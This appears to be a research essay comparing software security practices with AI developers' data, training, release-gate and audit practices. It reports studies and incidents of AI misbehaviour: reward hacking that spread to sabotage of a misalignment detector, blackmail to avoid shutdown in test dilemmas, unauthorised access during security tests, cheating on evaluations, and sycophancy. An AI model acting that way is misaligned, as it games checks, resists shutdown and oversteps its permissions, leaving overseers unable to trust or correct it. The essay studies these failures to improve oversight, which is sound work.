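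This is stronger evidence than anything in the BSIMM or Scorecard studies. The researchers changed the data but kept the model's design and the amount of training the same, so company size or conscientious staff cannot explain the difference. They also released their models and code, so others can check the results.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information.

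The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, so an attacker who continued for longer might succeed. The benchmark tests a model's knowledge, not whether the model would help anyone build a weapon. The "unrelated" abilities exclude harmless biology that uses the same words. A filter that removes one document in twelve for containing terms like "pathogen" probably makes the model somewhat less useful to medical students and vaccine researchers.

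The result doesn't carry over to poisoning either. The filter screens documents by topic, and a poisoned document can be about anything. The gibberish documents in the 250-document study would probably have passed the word search, since they started as ordinary text and had no particular subject.

### Tested and untested data practices

| Data practice | Evidence that it changes an outcome | What would test it further |
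|---|---|---|
| Filtering out hazardous topics | Controlled experiment: over ten times the resistance to retraining | Larger models, longer attacks and tests of harmless biology |
| Adding clean data to dilute poison | Experiments against it, at least when the data is mixed at random | Clean training after the poison, at full scale |
| Checking downloads against published hashes | A clear mechanism, but no count of attacks stopped | Swapping test files in a listed dataset and counting how many get through |
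| Reading a random sample | Arithmetic: good for common faults, poor for rare ones | Hidden test documents |
| Source records, dataset documentation and bills of materials | None | Timing how long a developer takes to name the models that used a given source |

Among the practices without outcome data, hash checks deserve the most confidence because, like Rust's compiler, they apply the same rule to every item and don't require anyone to judge whether a file looks suspicious. However, much of a pretraining dataset can't be checked this way because it comes from web pages for which no trusted hash exists.

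Records and documentation plausibly help because they should shorten the search after an incident, and because a developer that doesn't know what it trained on will struggle to filter or check anything. But a scorecard built from SP 800-218A and the agencies' guide would give most of its marks to such practices, because they are easy to ask about and to show an assessor. Filtering hazardous topics, which has the best evidence, would probably earn no marks under SP 800-218A because it isn't a cybersecurity measure.

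## Which security practices carry over to training and fine-tuning runs?

A model trained on clean data can still behave badly if the training run goes wrong. Like any large computing job, a run can be sabotaged by an intruder or misconfigured by an engineer, and software companies have decades of experience protecting such jobs. But a training run also shapes the model's behaviour, and most of that experience is with programs whose behaviour programmers specified in code.

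### The run as a computing job

An intruder who gets into the cluster training a model could replace a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through the run. The usual defences are to let few people write to checkpoint storage, have the system sign each checkpoint as it saves it, and have the next stage of training refuse any checkpoint whose signature doesn't match. These defences don't depend on what is in the file, so they protect weights as well as they protect any program.

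Change review also carries over, as long as it covers settings as well as code. A settings file may control which datasets the model trains on, how quickly training adjusts the weights and how much each part of the reward counts. Changing one of these settings takes a few seconds and can alter the model more than a month of programming would.

OpenSSF, the group behind Scorecard, also maintains SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for provenance. SLSA's *Security levels* lists four levels for building software. These requirements concern software packages, so the last column of the table is an inference about what each level could mean for a training run.

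| Build level | Requirement for software | Protects against | Possible meaning for a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Weights with no record of their origin |
| 1 | A record of how the developer built the package | Mistakes and poor documentation | A record of the code version, settings, datasets, reward code and starting checkpoint |
| 2 | A signed record, which a hosted build platform generates | Tampering after the build | The cluster's own software writes and signs the record, so a swapped weights file no longer matches it |
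| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build | Nobody, including the team that started the run, can interfere with it or forge its record |

According to SLSA's *Build*, level 0 is meant for builds that stay on one machine, such as quick test builds. The counterpart in training would be a small experiment whose weights nobody will use, and it makes sense to skip the paperwork for such runs. The current version of SLSA also rates how a developer looks after source code, with level 2 for history and provenance and level 3 for continuous technical controls.

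SLSA keeps these two tracks separate so that a company can get credit for progress on one without waiting for the other. This also avoids an average score that hides a zero on one track. The standard can add tracks without invalidating earlier levels, so a track for training data or rewards would fit the design.

Applying even level 1 to a large model would take some work. A software build often takes minutes, but a training run can last for months, during which engineers replace failed machines, go back to earlier checkpoints and adjust settings. The record would have to include every change. A released model is also the product of several runs, so each run's record would need the hash of the checkpoint it started from. If a firm fine-tunes another organisation's model that came without a record, the firm's own records can go back only as far as that model.

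Checking the record is also harder for a model. Someone who doubts a software package can sometimes rebuild it from the same source and see whether the result is identical, but this is rarely practical for a large training run. Outsiders would have to trust the platform that signed the record, so the hardening at level 3 probably matters more for models than for ordinary software.

A developer could reach level 3 with a model whose reward taught it to cheat. The record would accurately identify the reward code, which would help an investigator later, but level 3 has no requirements for the quality of the reward.

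### A flaw that has no line

In ordinary software, a reviewer can usually trace a flaw, such as a missing password check, to a specific place in the code. An engineer can then change that code, and a test can confirm that the change worked.

A trained system can have a flaw that isn't in its code. In a well-known experiment, developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case of right outputs for the wrong reasons. Every line of the training code could have been correct, and the reward was what the developers wanted. The flaw came from combining that reward with those levels, and it shows only when someone moves the coin.

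A November 2025 Anthropic study found a more serious effect. The researchers prepared a model with synthetic documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training programme, some of which it could pass by cheating. Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of its attempts, its misbehaviour scores rose on all six of their tests. The researchers also ran the same tasks with cheating discouraged, and that comparison makes coding practice an unlikely cause. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model also wrote a weakened version of a tool that was supposed to detect misalignment.

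The researchers had prepared the model in advance, so the study shows that cheating on real training tasks can spread into other behaviour, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in a normal run. The finding is still awkward for a security checklist, because the fault a reviewer might find is a coding task with a weak test, while the damage appears in situations unrelated to that task.

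Fine-tuning on a narrow task can have a similarly wide effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misbehaviour as broad but uneven, varying a lot from question to question. They tried several learning schedules, which control how fast training adjusts the weights, but none clearly made the model behave better while letting it learn the narrow task equally well.

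Researchers have found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. Two firms could therefore follow the same practices with the same data, and receive the same practice score, but get different behaviour because they started from different models.

### What a reviewer can see

Code review assumes that a competent reader can work out roughly what a change will do, which is a weak assumption for anything that shapes what a model learns. In the November 2025 study, The Decoder reported, strict instructions against cheating during training made the model more likely to sabotage and lie, while instructions that presented cheating as allowed reduced the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions also learns to disregard instructions. A reviewer comparing the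 two versions would almost certainly approve the strict one, and only an experiment could have shown which worked better.

Reviewers have a better chance of catching mistakes in the software around the reward. Developers want a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) to remain useful for monitoring, so they try to keep it out of the reward's input. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes two failures to do this. In one, Anthropic exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward while training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after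 noticing that earlier error.

These errors are ordinary software faults, in which code received an input it should not have had. Their consequences are unusual, though, because correcting the code doesn't undo what earlier models learned from the error. How much those models learned is a separate, harder question.

Anthropic disclosed these errors itself, and OpenAI mentioned a similar one in its comments for the AI Safety Index. A developer that never checks what information its reward function can access will have no such errors to disclose. Counting reported training errors would therefore penalise companies that check for them, just as adopting a security policy increases the number of flaws publicly recorded for a software project.

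### Bug reports for a tendency

A good bug report lists steps that reproduce the fault. But a learned tendency may appear in only a fraction of attempts, so one clean attempt after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs of a scenario, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tracker entry for model behaviour would therefore need a scenario, a number of runs and a rate of misbehaviour, measured again for every new version of the model.

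The nearest thing to a public tracker is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and scores how far each agent overstepped and how much it concealed. The entries are incidents rather than flaws, so a single tendency could lie behind ten of them, and one entry could have several causes.

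*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has a much larger collection, with 3,607 reports that users posted in public. An AI classifier rated about 41% of them as harmless and 3.4% as severe, but nobody has verified the events. Like vulnerability counts, the totals depend partly on how widely people use a product, and also on how inclined they are to complain.

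Bug tracking also involves tracing causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Investigators found that a third party had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the models internet access they should not have had. Explaining why the models then behaved as they did proved much harder. In September Anthropic reported that it could not identify a single root cause. It had seen biased reasoning decline across its models over time and suspected that newer training environments were responsible. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it has since added tests for it.

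### Repair by more training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of an attempt to fix a model's behaviour. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests. The Anthropic researchers fine-tuned copies of it on different material.

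| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas, behaving well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that also reason about values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

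The first attempt resembled a software team's response to a failing test. It used about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in very similar situations and removed only a third of the problem. Better examples brought the rate close to zero, but the models did no better on separate audits for other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

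A repair like that can leave a developer worse off, because most of the problem remains but the test no longer detects it. The advice data worked better, even though it bore little resemblance to the tests. In it, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave an opinion. It matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the text and also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader audit.

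Data quality also made a large difference. In the last step of preparing the advice, an AI model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. An assessor who asked whether a company trains its models on ethical advice would give the same mark with or without the rewriting.

Anthropic now makes such repairs in four steps. Its staff form a hypothesis about the cause, test it by experiment, look for a fix that also improves results on a test kept separate from training, and then apply the fix to a large run while watching for side effects. If they suspect one training task, for instance, they can run the training with and without it. They might then write in the tracker that "the rate fell when we removed this set of tasks", which is weaker evidence than a specific line of code but better than a guess.

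In this case, the most likely cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, while the tests gave the model control of tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool descriptions to the chat exercises helped, even though the model had no use for the tools in those exercises. Reviewing changes would not reveal a gap like this, because nobody had changed anything.

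The results come from one company's models, mostly small and mid-sized. Kutasov and colleagues also don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on training tasks that reward cheating. To prevent that, a developer has to fix the tasks and the rewards.

### Practices to add

No published survey of AI developers scores the four practices below. They are inferred from the cases above, and the last column gives a possible way for a developer to check whether each one works.

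| Candidate practice | Fault it is meant to catch | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| A second person reviews each reward and the inputs it receives | A reward that a model can earn without doing the job | Put known faults into copies of the reward code and count how many the reviewers find |
| Staff audit training tasks, starting with the highest-scoring attempts | Tasks that pay for cheating | Add some flawed tasks and count how many the audit finds |
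| The system logs the exact text that the reward code received | Reasoning exposed by mistake | Expose a few marked samples on purpose in a trial run and time how long the alarm takes |
| The team keeps some behaviour tests out of all training | Repairs that fix only the test | Compare these tests before and after each repair |

The log seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. If a fault exposed 8% of reasoning texts, spread evenly through a run, someone who read 30 random entries would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.92³⁰) of seeing at least one exposed text. A program could check every entry. Sampling works far better here than against data poisoning, because faulty code repeats its mistake thousands of times. However, staff would have to sample every stage of the run, because errors can cluster in one stage, as Anthropic's earlier error did near the end.

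Auditing tasks is slower, but a developer can narrow the search to high-scoring attempts, because a cheat that never earns a reward does little damage. An auditor should also check whether each task has an honest solution. Anthropic's new tests include a security exercise that nobody can solve within the rules, and a task like that in training could reward only rule-breaking.

Reviewing rewards overlaps with writing the "reward reports" that Spelda and Stritecky support. But a report describes what the developer intended, and a developer can complete one even if nobody has tried to break the reward.

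### Cheating rates as an outcome

If any of these practices work, models should cheat less, and outsiders have begun to measure this. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. CyberScoop reported that the more capable of the five models compared did not cheat more, and that the researchers attributed the differences between models to training and alignment techniques. Five models is a small sample, but if this result holds up, the cheating rate is a promising measure of how well a developer trains its models, because it doesn't simply reflect how advanced they are.

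The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file another team was still using.

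| Developer | Cheating rates of some of its models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Google | 8.0% to 19.5% (Gemini 4 models), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Developers of four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |

The small differences among the top models mean little. Faisal reports five repeats of each variant of a scenario. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single cheating run. The number of runs is probably somewhat larger, because 1.1% of 125 isn't a whole number. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is far too narrow to explain the gap between 4% and 63%.

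Gray Swan's test design avoids two problems with vulnerability counts. It gives every model the same tasks, as the fuzzing study of Office did with every version, so popularity doesn't distort the comparison. It also keeps the test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Gray Swan has mixed interests, since it pays for the public tests itself and sells private evaluations to developers.

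Another confounder is how thoroughly auditors look for cheating. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises from a well-known benchmark, with every run audited individually, and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. Earlier audits of the benchmark had found it in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Thoroughness doesn't explain the whole gap, because the audits covered different models and the 0.3% is a share of logs rather than successful runs. Still, if a company publishes a low rate from its own light audit, the rate may only reflect how little it checked.

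Instructions also affect cheating, and Kouremetis cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5% by adding stern warnings, although four models cheated more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports an even larger effect from the agents' surroundings, based on 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, with no earlier submissions to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Developers could therefore publish very different cheating rates for the same model depending on whether they test agents alone or in teams.

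OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates on Gray Swan's list, and they took the top two places in both SaferAI's scores and the AI Safety Index. This doesn't show that better safety practices produce more honest models, because the two companies are also among the richest developers, with the most staff to devote to the problem, and headcount alone predicted BSIMM scores fairly well. The list also mixes older and newer models. Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8% and Anthropic's from 4.1% to 14.1%, so a single score for a company's practices can't explain much of how its individual models behave.

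A developer could avoid most of this with an experiment on one model. It would fine-tune two copies from the same checkpoint, audit the tasks and rewards for only one, and give both to an outside tester who doesn't know which copy was audited. A large developer would have the resources to repeat the experiment for each practice it wants credit for.

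## Can a release decision be measured like a security gate?

Using each company's latest assessment between 2015 and 2020, Weir and colleagues found that 88% of the companies in the BSIMM survey had chosen where to put security gates and begun collecting the information needed to judge products, but only 43% enforced the gates and tracked exceptions. AI developers also set conditions for their last gate, the release of a finished model, and they too can write them down without ever holding a model back.

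### Defining a gate and enforcing it

In software, the gap between having security checkpoints and enforcing them has narrowed. On Black Duck's BSIMM15 scorecard, 109 of 121 companies (90%) had checkpoints and 72 (60%) enforced them, a difference of 31 percentage points, down from 45. The share of companies with checkpoints that enforced them rose from about half (43 of 88) to two-thirds (72 of 109), assuming every company that enforced checkpoints was also credited with defining them. The participants changed between the two periods, which may explain some of the rise.

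Securitm's *OWASP Building Security In Maturity Model* reproduces the BSIMM15 activity descriptions, which show how the two marks differ. Despite the title, OWASP does not run BSIMM. As in the second edition, a company can earn the first mark without stopping anything. To earn the second, it must make every project meet the conditions or go through a set procedure for an exception. Granting exceptions carelessly defeats the purpose. Another activity, which 69 companies had, requires the risk owner to sign off on the software before release. Only 13 companies fed data from development, such as records of ignored release conditions, back into their policies.

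Scorecards for AI developers contain little about enforcement. SaferAI scores the commitments in a company's safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute relied on companies' own answers about how far they had implemented theirs. Better evidence comes from individual decisions that companies have explained in detail.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The sycophantic new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took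 about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update went through several kinds of check before launch:

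| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive topics such as suicide | No problem that stopped the launch |
| A/B tests | Reactions of a small number of real users to the new version | Users seemed to like it |
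| Hands-on testing | The impressions of experienced staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Flattery and excessive agreement | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the hands-on testers explicitly flagged it. Some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and its experts' vague unease. It relied on the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

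OpenAI's A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the update had just added a reward for the same feedback. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, so the test was a poor check on the fault the new reward was likely to cause. The gate would have been more informative with a measure that training did not reward.

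An assessor using BSIMM's definitions could reasonably have credited OpenAI with both defined and enforced gates that week, because its safety evaluations could block a launch. But those evaluations focused on malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as hallucination (making things up) and deception mostly to track progress, so it had a checkpoint for the model's general behaviour but did not enforce it. It had no checkpoint for sycophancy. A yes/no mark for "enforces release gates" would have hidden these differences.

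After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and said it would publish known limitations even for small updates.

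These are sensible changes, but most of them were promises when OpenAI announced them. The rule on qualitative evidence will also be hard to apply consistently. Expert testers will sometimes dislike a model that is fine, and two careful assessors can disagree about the same evidence, as happened in the SPICE trials. Someone still has to decide how much unease should stop a launch.

### Testing a gate

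The simplest measure of a gate is how often it stops a release, but this is hard to interpret. A gate that never stops one may be ineffective, or the teams may have learned what they need to do to pass. BSIMM's description recommends enforcing conditions once most teams know how to meet them, so a well-run programme could have very few stops.

A developer could learn more by testing the gate. OpenAI could put the April 2025 version of GPT-4o through its current review without telling the reviewers which model it was. If they approved it, the changes to the review since then would have achieved little. Adding a few more models with known faults would give a catch rate, the share of faulty models that reviewers stop. The trial would also need sound models, because a review that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Suppose two teams each review ten faulty models and ten sound ones. The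 first team stops nine faulty models and six sound ones, while the second stops seven faulty models and one sound one. The second team makes fewer mistakes, four against seven, but the first is the better choice if releasing a faulty model does much more harm than delaying a sound one.

A developer could also record how many faults get past its gate and how long it takes to withdraw a bad model. After completing the April rollout, OpenAI took about two days to make its first correction and about four to finish restoring the old version. It could act this quickly because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that publishes weights cannot recall them, so its release gate has to catch more faults.

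None of the scorecards for AI developers includes such a trial. It would cost little compared with training a model, since the developer already has the old versions of its models. But only the developer could run it, and it would have good reason to keep a poor result private.

### A threshold just under two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated, because safety work may not keep up if models help build their successors quickly. Either observed or expected acceleration can meet the threshold. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

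A software gate normally depends on something that has already happened, such as a failed test. Acting on a forecast allows precautions to be in place before the danger arrives. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could simply forecast slower progress. Anthropic's statement carries some extra weight because a company that misleads investors in such a filing risks being sued.

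Three months earlier, Anthropic had taken a different position. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the company's August risk report with what outsiders later learned about the private one. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible.

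METR had access to the private version and much other internal data. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, and also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

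Both versions of Anthropic's report could be accurate, because 1.97 is less than two. But the estimate is uncertain and the threshold is exact. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in the estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. With an estimate of 1.97, the chance that the true value is above two is about 46%, so "not yet" is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. To be 90% sure of being under the threshold, the company would need an estimate of about 1.6 or lower (2 − 1.28 × 0.3). A developer could write such a margin into its framework, and an outsider could then check whether the developer had applied it.

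METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR published both documents on 5 November, and Anthropic declared its threshold met five days later. The timing doesn't prove that the review caused the declaration, since Anthropic had its own data and knew about METR's work before the public did.

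The case is good evidence that outsiders can improve a self-assessment. Readers could not have worked out from the public report alone how close the company's own estimate was to the threshold. But readers of METR's assessment face a milder version of the same problem, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

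Anthropic made no redactions to METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered a different section of the August report. However, the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. The public could therefore read all of the light review but only a heavily redacted version of the deep one. The deep review was probably still more useful, because METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely.

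Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged the weakness of self-reporting in a September essay. He noted that the company's risk reports run to hundreds of pages but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### Three decisions to wait

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced a set of voluntary delays by the company, each at a different point in a model's development.

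| Decision | What it holds back | What should end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Better protection of the weights and better alignment |
| 14-day wait, as an experiment | Use of each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable | The end of the 14 days |
| Pause on general release | Public access to new frontier models | Better filters against misuse |

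The first decision most resembles a security gate at the start of the pipeline. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay's explanation that Anthropic would require "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training its next generation of models. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident prompted the delay, as Ortutay (2026) also reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

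Anyone can check that six weeks have passed. The more important check, whether security and alignment have reached the higher standard, requires inside access. If the work is unfinished in January, an enforced gate would stay closed even though a fixed delay would have ended. It is even less clear that the 14-day wait would work as an enforced gate, because time is its only stated condition. The wait gives staff a chance to test a new model before it starts helping to build the next one, but it will prevent harm only if a worrying result can extend it.

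Outsiders can check the pause on general release more easily, since they would notice a new model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Once the company releases a model again, outside testers could also measure whether the filters have improved.

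Framework scores would not have reflected any of this. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, which would lower its mark on SaferAI's criterion for halting policies, but in November it delayed a training run. A company could also earn a high mark for keeping such a promise in its framework, even if it never acted on it.

A voluntary decision is also easy to reverse. In September, after earlier slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". The November decisions are an improvement by that standard, because they have stated reasons and two have a stated length. But Anthropic still sets the conditions and decides when it has met them.

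### Harms that come before release

Two of Anthropic's three delays apply before any customer sees the model, which makes sense because some risks begin before release. A thief can steal weights as soon as a training run saves its first useful checkpoint. A model that helps with a company's own research can speed up the development of its successor or sabotage the work, even if the company never releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems. Ball lists this incident among Amodei's reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development.

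A developer therefore needs gates at several points, and the evidence available at each is different:

- **Before pretraining**, there is no model to test. The developer can only rely on forecasts of what it will be able to do and on checks of the security around it.
- **Before risky evaluations**, the question is whether the test environment would hold a model that tried to leave it. Staff can answer this by trying to break out themselves.
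- **Before internal use**, the developer can test the model's behaviour, but has no experience of it in everyday work.
- **Before public release**, it has the results of all the earlier tests and a record of what the model did inside the company.

Maturity models are probably most useful at the first two gates, because much of the evidence there concerns ordinary security practices that an assessor can inspect. At the last gate, a list of practices is a poor substitute for testing the model. Software companies need the early gates less, because an unfinished program usually does nothing until someone runs it and doesn't help write the next version.

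### Outside auditors

Microsoft's SDL gave the final security review to a central team so that a product's builders did not judge it alone, but the reviewers still worked for Microsoft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check the claims of leading AI developers, using confidential information that the companies would share under strict conditions. The auditors would examine training processes and governance records and interview staff. They would cover a company's practices as a whole, including its internal use of models, because harm can occur without a release.

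The proposal's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rate how much confidence readers can have in an audit, whereas maturity levels rate a company's practices. At the lower AALs, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for developers of advanced AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a broader look at the company's risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

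This would fix a weakness in the existing scorecards, where a confident mark based on a company's own questionnaire looks the same as one based on interviews and logs. A reader could see both that the company enforces a release gate and how well someone has checked. For example, "enforced, on the company's word" is a much weaker finding than "enforced, according to auditors who read the release records".

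Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when they no longer hold. That suits AI better than BSIMM's approach, in which a company's old marks can stay in the data for years. The GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour within two days, so an audit from the week before would have been out of date. A rule requiring a new review after each major change might have caught this.

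The proposal draws on experience in other industries, but it has no data on whether audits make AI models safer. Auditors may also go easy on a company that chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a public-interest body to oversee the auditors. They acknowledge that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR and SaferAI, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

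### California and the EU

Two sets of rules already give governments a role in checking gates. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publicly explain any material change to it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

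SB 53 also requires developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. However, the law does not require an independent audit, so the state may depend on whistleblowers to learn that a company has ignored one of its own conditions.

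The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which experts drafted for the European Commission, appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, they promise to define measurable tiers of risk in advance and to go ahead with development or release only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally before it enters the EU market. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

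This is closer to an enforced gate than the Californian law is. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a signatory still proposes its own tiers and judges its own results first. A model can also go on sale without the AI Office's approval, so the first outside decision may come after customers have it.

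### Do penalties reward vague frameworks?

If a government can punish a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers will want a framework that is hard to break. They will prefer "We may consider further safeguards if appropriate" to "We will not release a model that fails this test" because the vaguer wording creates almost no legal risk. Fines could then fall on developers that made precise promises and miss those that promised nothing.

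The incentive varies in size. If a company thinks there is a 20% chance that it will break a precise commitment, the largest Californian penalty for a single violation has an expected cost of $200,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Bad publicity and private lawsuits probably matter more. A European fine could be much larger, up to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, but it would punish a breach of the AI Act, not of the framework itself.

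Companies also have reasons to use vague wording besides fear of penalties, and may simply want to keep their options open. By August 2025, before California passed SB 53, xAI had replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework.

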